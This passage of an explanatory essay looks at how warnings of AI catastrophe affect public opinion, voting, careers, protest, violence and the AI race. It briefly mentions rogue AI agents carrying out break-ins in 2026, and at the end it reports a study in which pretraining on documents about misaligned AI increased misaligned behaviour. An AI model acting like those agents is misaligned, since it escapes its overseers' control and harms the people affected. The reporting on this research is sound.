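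Forecasts of AI's arrival are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe, which seldom have a firm date. Even when they do, survival may be only weak evidence against them. If humanity is still here in 2036, that will hardly count against Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at a little over 10%. He gave survival a probability of almost 90%, and a sceptic who put the chance of extinction at 1% gave it 99%, so survival would favour the sceptic by a factor of only about 1.1. It would favour the same sceptic by a factor of about 20 over somebody who had been 95% sure of extinction by then. MIRI's forecast is even harder to test, because it applies only if someone builds superintelligence and can't be proved wrong if nobody does.

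Yudkowsky has one dated bet, made in 2017 with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky said at the time that the bet didn't necessarily express a firm forecast, and joked that he wanted to put Caplan's remarkable record of winning bets to good use.

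## Does fear of AI catastrophe lead people to act?

In psychology, a fear appeal is a message meant to change people's behavior by frightening them. In a 1953 experiment, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave students talks on tooth decay, and the most frightening talk changed their habits least. In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, the best-known explanation for such results.

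As *From Information Exposure to Protective Behaviors* describes the model, people first judge a threat by how bad it is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial, they ignore it. Otherwise they judge their efficacy, which is whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. They try to reduce the danger if they think their efficacy is greater than the threat, but if they think the threat is greater, they try to reduce their fear instead by avoiding the subject or denying the problem.

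A warning that everyone will almost certainly die describes the most severe threat possible and may leave readers with very little sense of efficacy. Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" can be read as an attempt to solve this problem, since it gave people with almost no hope something they could still achieve. But Witte's model has no common scale for threat and efficacy, so it is hard to predict whether a particular warning will produce action or denial.

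The largest review of the experiments is encouraging for people who issue warnings. Tannenbaum, Albarracín and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 127 articles covering 248 groups and 27,372 people. They measured the effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour as

d = (average after the more frightening message − average in the comparison group) / standard deviation

and found an average d of 0.29. If we pick one person at random from each group, there is about a 58% chance that the one who got the more frightening message is closer to what the campaign wanted. With no effect it would be 50%. The effect was about twice as large when the message also told people what they could do, and larger for one-time actions than for repeated ones.

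This supports only half of Witte's model. Advice about what to do helped, but frightening messages without it still had a small positive effect on average. The model might lead us to expect denial instead. Dolores Albarracín said in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that there were "no identifiable circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire. Critics think this is too strong. *Going with the Grain of Cognition*, an article on vaccination, cites an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which some frightening material about childhood diseases seems to have made parents more worried about vaccines. A minority may also respond by denying the danger even when the average effect is positive.

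Albarracín herself advised against relying on fear alone. Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) adds that the experiments compared more and less frightening messages, not frightened and calm people. Evidence about behaviour is scarcer than evidence about opinions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, adding fear to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

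Most of these experiments were about health, and a person who fears tetanus can get an injection that works. Nobody can get vaccinated against superintelligence. Suppose that letters from ten million people to their representatives would together lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. If every letter counts equally, one letter lowers it by

0.01 / 10,000,000 = 1 in a billion

The letter does almost nothing for the writer's own safety. But with 8 billion people alive, it saves eight lives on average, so a person who cares about strangers has a strong reason to write it. That person would still be right to think that their own letter will almost certainly make no difference, and health campaigns seldom have to overcome that thought.

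### Extinction, jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which warnings about AI people find most persuasive, aiming to find out what would make them sign a petition or contact a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and the least compelling.

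Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average score. According to the paper's abstract, they came last in every demographic group, but in the results section they ranked last or second-last in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about AI and weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so people weren't simply put off by the idea of mass death.

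Two of the paper's four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. The others work at Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The authors take the risk of extinction seriously and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish for that theme to fail. But they had already argued for talking about more familiar harms, and they present the test as confirming that view.

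Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the scores for individual messages are fairly precise. The scores for themes are less reliable, because three sentences can't represent every way of talking about extinction. One poorly received message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the score for the whole mental health theme. The method also forces people to rank the messages, so the theme that comes last might still persuade many people on its own.

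A larger difficulty is that the study asked people to choose between messages and did not test whether they would act. The researchers' own focus groups suggest that concern may not lead to political action. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Similarly, in Menon and Zhang's experiment, warnings of job losses increased worry without increasing support for government help.

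Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why warnings about extinction do badly: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to things they can relate to their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct evidence that these explanations apply to AI. They also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed the aftermath of a nuclear war and helped to raise public concern. They respond that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If they are right, real accidents could make AI catastrophe easier to imagine than it was in October 2025.

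### Should people say what tests well?

Soares's 2025 essay "A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger" argues that people who fear extinction should say so plainly and without embarrassment. He found that officials often took the danger more seriously when he did. This is one campaigner's account of his own meetings, but the argument doesn't depend only on what persuades officials. If someone thinks AI will probably kill everyone but talks only about jobs, listeners will get a false idea of what that person believes.

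People worried about familiar harms from AI may also support remedies that don't reduce the risk of catastrophe. Retraining programmes, for example, would help people who lose their jobs but wouldn't make a superintelligence safer. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about familiar harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability laws that also reduce the larger danger. They concede that it could instead lead only to measures such as age limits for chatbots.

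When campaigners choose messages by how well they score with test audiences, the messages also become less useful as evidence. If campaigners would say whatever scored best, a listener learns almost nothing about the danger from their choice of subject. The same applies to someone who exaggerates the risk of extinction because fear attracts attention.

A campaigner who sincerely worries about both jobs and extinction has to mention one of them first, and can start with the one listeners care about without deceiving anyone. Hoes and Gilardi's results also suggest that raising one concern needn't crowd out the other. But the strategy is honest only if the campaigner answers truthfully when asked what they fear most.

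### Concern and votes in 2026

Most Americans were worried about AI by 2026. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people at random, and each found more negative views than positive ones. In one result, from a Quinnipiac poll in September, 38% of people were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", or 73% in all.

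Concern doesn't measure how likely people think extinction is, since a person who puts the risk at 1% could sensibly be very concerned about it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports that 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Many people who fear for human survival may therefore have war or terrorism in mind. Still, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development.

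This concern can't be attributed to catastrophic framing alone. Quinnipiac conducted its September poll after both the summer's break-ins by AI agents and Coxon's resignation, so the results can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the incidents. The warnings also cited real events.

Older polls have the same problem. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked for years whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited:

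| Year | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 polls. The open letter and the Statement on AI Risk appeared in that period, but millions of people also first used ChatGPT then. The figure stayed about the same over the next three years, despite more warnings, including *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Pew conducted its 2026 poll in June, before the break-ins.

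Polls that asked other questions got different results. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* describes a Gallup poll in which nearly 40% of adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. But in Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September. The rogue agents and talk of extinction that summer seem to have had little effect on that opinion, perhaps because people were thinking of work and school.

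Concern about AI affected few people's choice of candidate in the November midterm elections, although one exit poll could suggest otherwise:

| What the poll measured | Share of voters | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| AI was what drove their vote | 1% | Adam Mills |
| AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country | 3% | Reason |
| AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote | 56% | Gage |

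The first figure comes from a Republican pollster cited by Newsweek's Adam Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. The second comes from an October NBC poll cited in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), and the third comes from NBC's exit poll, cited in Gage (2026), *The AI Factions*. The low figures come from questions about people's main reason or top issue, whereas the exit poll let voters call any number of things a major factor. Someone who voted mainly because of high prices could also call data centres a major factor, and many people blame data centres for their electricity bills.

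Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for Transformer, concluded that this was not "the AI election". He thought AI hadn't decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. On the ballot measures, the side opposed to data centres won 40 of 41 local contests, in places that voted for either party.

Voters had many reasons to oppose data centres that had nothing to do with extinction, including water use, noise and electricity bills. According to Adam Mills, Nathaniel Persily of Stanford said in a Newsweek webinar that wider anxieties about AI also influenced how people saw the buildings, and that warnings from AI executives had reinforced those anxieties. If he is right, Witte's model offers a plausible explanation for why voters acted on that anxiety by opposing data centres. A voter can't do much about superintelligence, but can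 vote against a nearby building and probably win. No poll seems to have tested this.

### Careers, donations and protest

A few people have changed their lives because of AI risk. The best figures count jobs but don't record why people took them. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. Some surely joined out of fear, but others may have joined because the research was interesting or because funders had created more jobs.

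Individual stories show the motive more clearly, though not how common it is. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, believing this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later changed its policy and let him keep the shares. Another person left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as a student and went to work at the Center for AI Safety. In 2025 the former student told Forbes about fearing that AGI might arrive and kill people before graduation.

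Small numbers of committed people can also raise a lot of money. In *The AI midterms have already begun*, Hashim describes long LessWrong posts urging donations to two candidates for Congress, Alex Bores and Scott Wiener. Many commenters said they were giving each candidate the $7,000 maximum. Bores raised $1.2 million on his first day, which is equivalent to about 171 donations of that size. Hashim thinks donations from LessWrong users may partly explain the total, but the comments don't show how much of the money came from them.

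In the midterms, political groups that supported AI safety or populist opposition to AI companies spent $44.4 million, according to Gage, while the industry's supporters spent $27.9 million. The larger sum includes groups that care mainly about jobs and corporate power, so only part of it reflects fear of extinction. These groups' successes are also hard to interpret, because Democrats won so heavily that many of the candidates the groups helped or opposed would have won or lost anyway.

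Protests have attracted fewer people than donations and petitions. Signing a petition takes a minute, and more than 100,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. About 60 people attended a PauseAI protest outside Google DeepMind's London office that summer. If 38% of American adults are very concerned about human survival, that is roughly 100 million people, nearly all of whom have never been to a protest about it. The same is true of most political causes, but it shows that people can report strong concern in a poll without protesting. Yudkowsky and Soares tried to counter the feeling that one person can't matter by asking readers to pledge to march in Washington only if 100,000 people made the same pledge.

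Some people have gone as far as hunger strikes. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing more advanced models if its competitors agreed to stop too. Trazzi ended his strike after about a week, Sheremet after about two and Reichstadter after about a month, without getting the commitments they wanted. The strikes are good evidence that all three sincerely believed in the danger, but they don't show how large it is.

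### Distress, savings and children

There are no good estimates of how many people suffer serious distress because of AI risk. Alkhalifah and colleagues (2024) surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia about existential anxiety and AI, and 96% reported a fear of death connected with AI. Such a high figure probably reflects the survey's questions more than people's daily lives.

Research on climate change gives a better idea of what a useful survey might find. In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries about climate change. More than half agreed that humanity was doomed, 45% said their feelings about the climate harmed their daily lives, and 39% were hesitant to have children. These answers are self-reported, and hesitant people may have children anyway, but the results suggest that a widely publicised danger can distress many people who never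 become activists. However, climate change, unlike AI catastrophe, is already causing visible damage.

The evidence about savings is mostly anecdotal. Soares told The Atlantic in August 2025 that he wasn't saving for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wasn't saving for it either, but partly because he expected AI to have automated everything by then, if people were still alive. People can therefore decide not to save because they expect a wonderful future, as well as because they expect extinction.

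Most estimates of AI risk don't justify giving up on retirement. Suppose a person divides a sum between spending now and spending in old age, and each doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction. If p is the chance that a catastrophe comes first, the best share to save is

(1 − p) / (2 − p)

| Chance of catastrophe before retirement | Best share to save |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 47% |
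| 25% | 43% |
| 98% | 2% |

A person who puts the risk at 25%, the median among AI safety leaders, should save only about a seventh less than someone who sees no risk. Saving almost nothing makes sense only for someone who is nearly certain of disaster or expects not to need the money.

Larger groups may respond to such fears too. In 1990 the economist Joel Slemrod found that people saved less in countries where more of the public thought a world war was likely. The countries differed in many other ways, so the correlation is only suggestive. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for AI.

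There doesn't seem to be a survey of how many people have decided against having children because of AI. Parents in these communities have written about the question. Julia Wise, who works on community health in effective altruism, wrote "Raising children on the eve of AI" (2024) about how to bring children up when the world may soon become much better or much worse. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) encouraged readers to have children if they wanted them and to keep saving. He argued that people should make choices they could live with if the world didn't end, and that a normal life would also help them think clearly. Advice like this suggests that readers were asking about these decisions, but it doesn't show how many had already changed their plans.

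### Violence

Few reports connect violence with fear of AI, and several of them concern accusations rather than proven facts. The deadliest cases involve a small group that outlets call the Zizians, who came from the fringes of the rationalist community. The authorities have linked the group to six deaths in the United States between 2022 and 2025, including those of a landlord, a married couple and a border agent. Its members feared dangerous AI but also held extreme views about animals and personal identity. The victims had nothing to do with AI development, and there is little sign that fear of AI motivated the killings. Other rationalists had published warnings about the group and kept some of its members away from events years before most of the deaths.

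In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to stay inside its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from a man who had belonged to the protest group Stop AI. The group said he had attacked another member and renounced nonviolence. It had expelled him and alerted the police and AI companies because it feared he might hurt the companies' employees.

In April 2026 prosecutors accused a 20-year-old man from Texas of throwing a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home and then threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. According to the federal complaint, he was carrying a document about the danger of extinction from AI. This ties the accusation to fear of AI catastrophe much more directly than anything in the Zizian cases. His lawyer said he had been in a mental health crisis. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had joined its public chat server but had no role in the organisation.

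Some critics blame Yudkowsky's language, especially his call in *Time* for governments to be willing to bomb data centres. Yudkowsky says he was describing how states should enforce a treaty. He opposes attacks by individuals and argues that they couldn't stop AI development, because other people and countries would continue it. A few cases can't show whether grim warnings make violence more likely, since almost everyone who reads such warnings stays peaceful and a disturbed person may attach himself to any cause.

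## Have the warnings slowed AI development or sped it up?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who took seriously the warnings that AI could end in disaster. Critics of the AI risk communities, and some members, think the warnings helped start the race to build AI that the communities had warned against.

### From warnings to companies

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They looked for an investor who would take human-level AI seriously at the Singularity Institute's yearly conference. According to *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to speak there because he wanted one minute with Peter Thiel. A *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, describes how Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Thiel became DeepMind's first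 investor. He had also given early funding to Yudkowsky's institute, according to New Statesman (2025).

The communities introduced DeepMind to Thiel, but fear of catastrophe probably had little to do with his decision to invest. Another *Book Review* of Mallaby's history says Thiel liked DeepMind partly because it was a contrarian bet, and stopped investing by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and too mainstream.

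Fear played a larger part at OpenAI. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, after Elon Musk had tried to buy it. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later Altman proposed a project to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". In another email, which OpenAI has published, he planned to require the board's consent before anyone released technology that could compromise the safety of humanity.

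These emails are better evidence of the founders' motives than later interviews, because they were private at the time. But Altman was asking for help from a man well known for fearing AI, so he had a reason to stress safety.

In January 2016 an acquaintance warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to share its research openly might increase the danger, and sent him an essay by Scott Alexander. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, replied that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. Musk agreed, and neither suggested slowing down. The next month Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI should pay whatever it took to hire the best people.

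In a 2023 tweet, Altman said Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and suggested that this could one day merit a Nobel Peace Prize, according to *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023). The Spectator's *The end is nigh* adds that Altman called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman should know why he started the company, but he may also have been teasing a critic who had cried alone at night when he learned of OpenAI's creation. It is hard to believe that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, since the researchers who invented the methods behind modern AI surely did more.

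Dario Amodei also worried about AI risk before he started his company. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, links to a long October 2013 discussion of AI risk between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others, when Amodei didn't work in technology. By 2017 Amodei was at OpenAI and feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021.

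People worried about AI risk helped fund OpenAI and Anthropic. *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, a forum post, lists a $30 million grant to OpenAI from Open Philanthropy, and investments in Anthropic by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor. It also lists a $500 million investment in Anthropic by FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was an effective altruist. A commenter on the post objected that the OpenAI grant might have sped up dangerous AI even if it made OpenAI safer. The grant was more than a fifth of the roughly $135 million that OpenAI raised in donations, but small next to the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in 2019.

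### Better us than someone else

Altman's 2015 reasoning is now a common defence of building AI while fearing it. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) summarises this defence as the claim that the risk itself justifies building the technology, because worse people will build it if conscientious people don't.

A simple model shows what this argument needs. Let r₁ be the risk of catastrophe if a careful company builds superintelligence, r₂ the risk if a careless one does, and q the chance that a careless company will build it if the careful one stays out. Building it reduces the risk only if

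r₁ < q × r₂

Suppose the risk is 20% if the careful company builds the AI first (r₁) and 30% if a careless company does (r₂). If the careless company is certain to build it otherwise (q is 100%), the careful company reduces the risk from 30% to 20% by going first. If q is only 50%, staying out would leave a risk of 15%, so building increases the risk. Building can also increase the risk when q is 100%, if the extra competition makes everyone hurry. If that raises r₁ from 20% to 35%, the risk is higher than the 30% from the careless company alone.

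People who agree about the danger can want opposite things, depending on whether they think superintelligence can be stopped. Someone who thinks governments could stop it will campaign for a treaty, while someone who thinks nobody can may start an AI company. More fear strengthens both motives. Musk acted on both in March 2023, when he registered a new AI company, xAI, and two weeks later supported the open letter asking for a pause.

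Competition between countries leads to a similar argument. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* describes an essay in which Amodei argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He names both rogue AI and repression by autocratic states as dangers, and a company that fears both can justify almost any speed. A government official who reads *AI 2027* could conclude either that the United States must slow down or that it must stay ahead of China.

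The argument's weakest point is that founders judge the safety of their own companies, and they can't all be the safest. OpenAI's founders thought they would be more careful than Google, and Anthropic's thought they would be more careful than OpenAI. Each new company also makes it more likely that someone will build superintelligence, which gives the next founder a better excuse to start another.

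Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The reviewer who described Thiel's motives disagrees, pointing out that countries have agreed to limit nuclear weapons even when they were more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now. The reviewer also thinks Altman and Musk set off the race for reasons unrelated to China. According to *Book Review*, Mallaby writes that Musk and another OpenAI backer, Reid Hoffman, attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board and then used what they heard to double-cross Hassabis.

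### Research, testing and laws

The warnings also led to much of the current work on preventing a catastrophe. Most early funding for alignment research came from donors who feared extinction. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, grew out of Paul Christiano's nonprofit. Its staff helped develop the idea of a policy that requires stronger safeguards for AI systems with more dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic published such a policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

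Governments also responded. In November 2023 Britain set up an institute to test advanced models and held an international summit on AI safety, where three of the four discussions of risk covered subjects related to existential risk. In 2025 California passed a law, SB 53, that requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety had co-sponsored an earlier, stricter bill, which the governor vetoed.

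It is much harder to show that any of this slowed AI development. SB 53 and the company policies mostly require tests, safeguards and reports, and no leading company announced a six-month pause after the 2023 letter. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei portrays political institutions as very slow.

The best example of restraint, which also shows its limits, is Anthropic's decision to hold back a chatbot it had built before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The same *Book Review* says OpenAI then rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its own. Mallaby concludes that the incentives for gradual progress crumbled once consumers had embraced ChatGPT. If the story is right, Anthropic's caution delayed its own product but not the industry, and Anthropic's existence may have made OpenAI hurry.

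Safety research can speed up AI too. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from people's judgements of their behaviour. They saw it as a step towards alignment, and OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Christiano has argued that the work had little effect on the speed of progress because others would soon have developed the method themselves. He was judging his own work, but the method is simple enough that he may well be right.

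### What would have happened without the warnings?

We can learn from emails why Altman wanted to start OpenAI, but not what Google would have done if he hadn't. Much of the technical progress had nothing to do with fear of catastrophe. In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two students made the breakthrough in image recognition that started the current boom, and in 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. DeepMind might also have found another investor, since Hassabis was determined enough to spend a year trying to reach Thiel.

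Even so, the warnings probably made the AI race start sooner. Google had built capable chatbots before ChatGPT but was reluctant to release them, and OpenAI, which made ChatGPT, might not have existed if its founders hadn't feared that Google would control superintelligence. Nobody knows whether the race started a few months or several years earlier as a result.

Companies would also have paid for some safety work without the warnings, because customers don't want AI that lies or deletes their files. Break-ins like those of July 2026 would have led to demands for regulation even if nobody had mentioned extinction. But few companies would have paid people to study whether a future AI might deceive its makers, so the warnings probably made the most difference to research with no immediate commercial use.

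Knowing whether the warnings sped up AI development doesn't settle whether they did good or harm, because faster progress doesn't always mean more danger. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that the warnings brought superintelligence forward from seven years away to five but raised the number of safety researchers from 100 to 1,000. Those researchers would do 5,000 person-years of work instead of 700. If alignment mainly needs more research, the warnings helped despite speeding up AI. If governments mainly need time to agree on a treaty, or if each experiment has to wait for the one before, the two lost years could matter more than the extra researchers.

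### Is talk of extinction a sales pitch?

Critics also complain that talk of extinction advertises the companies' products. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* argued in 2023 that "The paranoia is the marketing". It compared the alarm about AI to the earlier alarm about disinformation on Facebook, which supported Facebook's sales pitch to advertisers, who would love a machine that can persuade anyone of anything.

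The charge returned in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation and the executives' calls for a slowdown. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) says that stories of rogue agents generate press coverage and impress investors. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026), published in Fortune the next month, argues that warnings of extinction can also advertise the technology's extraordinary power. Jacobin calls such talk "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype".

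Critics may mean that executives warn of extinction to make money, or that the warnings make them money whether or not they intend it. The claim about motive is weaker. Alexander points out that Amodei was worried years before he had anything to sell, and that many people with nothing to gain share the worry. He cites AI Impacts' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Coxon and Kokotajlo risked large sums by leaving their companies.

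This is strong evidence that executives didn't invent the danger to sell chatbots, though some may now choose when and how to mention it with their investors in mind. But the criticism from Jacobin and Ball doesn't depend on deliberate deception. Jacobin accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, and Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks the industry has come to believe its own myth of geniuses whose inventions are too powerful for anyone else to understand.

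The evidence that the warnings help AI companies is mixed. These companies have raised enormous sums while warning about extinction, but they also had products that people wanted. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried about extinction, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so a founder can attract investors without talk of doom. But LeCun is famous, and one example isn't enough to show how much the warnings help other companies raise money.

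Warning against your own product can also cost money. On 14 September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had backed a slowdown, Nvidia's shares fell 3.3%, AMD's 4%, and those of the memory makers Micron and Sandisk about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). This counts against the idea that every warning raises the value of AI stocks. But these companies supply hardware, so the fall doesn't measure what Anthropic or OpenAI lost. Investors may also have disliked the prospect of slower growth more than the talk of danger.

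Others suspect that the companies want rules only they can afford to follow. That is a reasonable worry about any industry that asks for regulation, but SB 53 is a poor example because its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### Present harms

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that, whatever the executives' motives, talk of existential risk lets companies avoid addressing the harms AI already causes. She finds the timing suspicious, because the executives called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who defended Coxon against false attacks on his record, partly agrees. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he says that a constant focus on the end of the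 world has made the situation worse.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of such distraction in individuals, but institutions might still be distracted, because they have to divide their budgets and agendas. The year 2023 is a useful test of this, because extinction became a prominent public subject that spring. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. President Biden's executive order on AI in October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. In November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

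Other evidence from Britain fits the critics' view better. Most of the discussions of risk at the 2023 summit were about extreme dangers. In 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. But the government was also responding to changes in politics and security, so fear of extinction may not have been the reason.

Lennard's example of data centres is easier to check, since opponents won nearly all of the local ballot measures on them less than two months after the executives' warnings. Talk of extinction evidently didn't distract those voters from data centres. It could still have taken money or attention from less visible problems, such as biased hiring software. We can't tell from the grants either, because groups working on present harms might have received even more without the talk of extinction.

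Ball also thinks journalists have let the industry set the terms of the debate because they assume the people who build AI must know best. Marcus similarly separates what Coxon could observe at OpenAI and Anthropic from what lies outside his expertise. An AI researcher may know a lot about training language models without knowing how hard it would be to kill everyone with a virus, or how governments would react to an attack.

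### Stories about hostile AI as training data

Writing about dangerous AI could also make AI more dangerous by becoming part of its training data. A language model trained on many stories about treacherous AI systems may learn to behave like one. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI notably increased misaligned behaviour, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them. The experiment is good evidence that such text can affect how a model behaves, but it doesn't measure how much harm real warnings do, because the large drop came from adding good examples. Tice and colleagues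 recommend that developers choose training data with alignment in mind, which they can do without anyone giving up writing about the danger.
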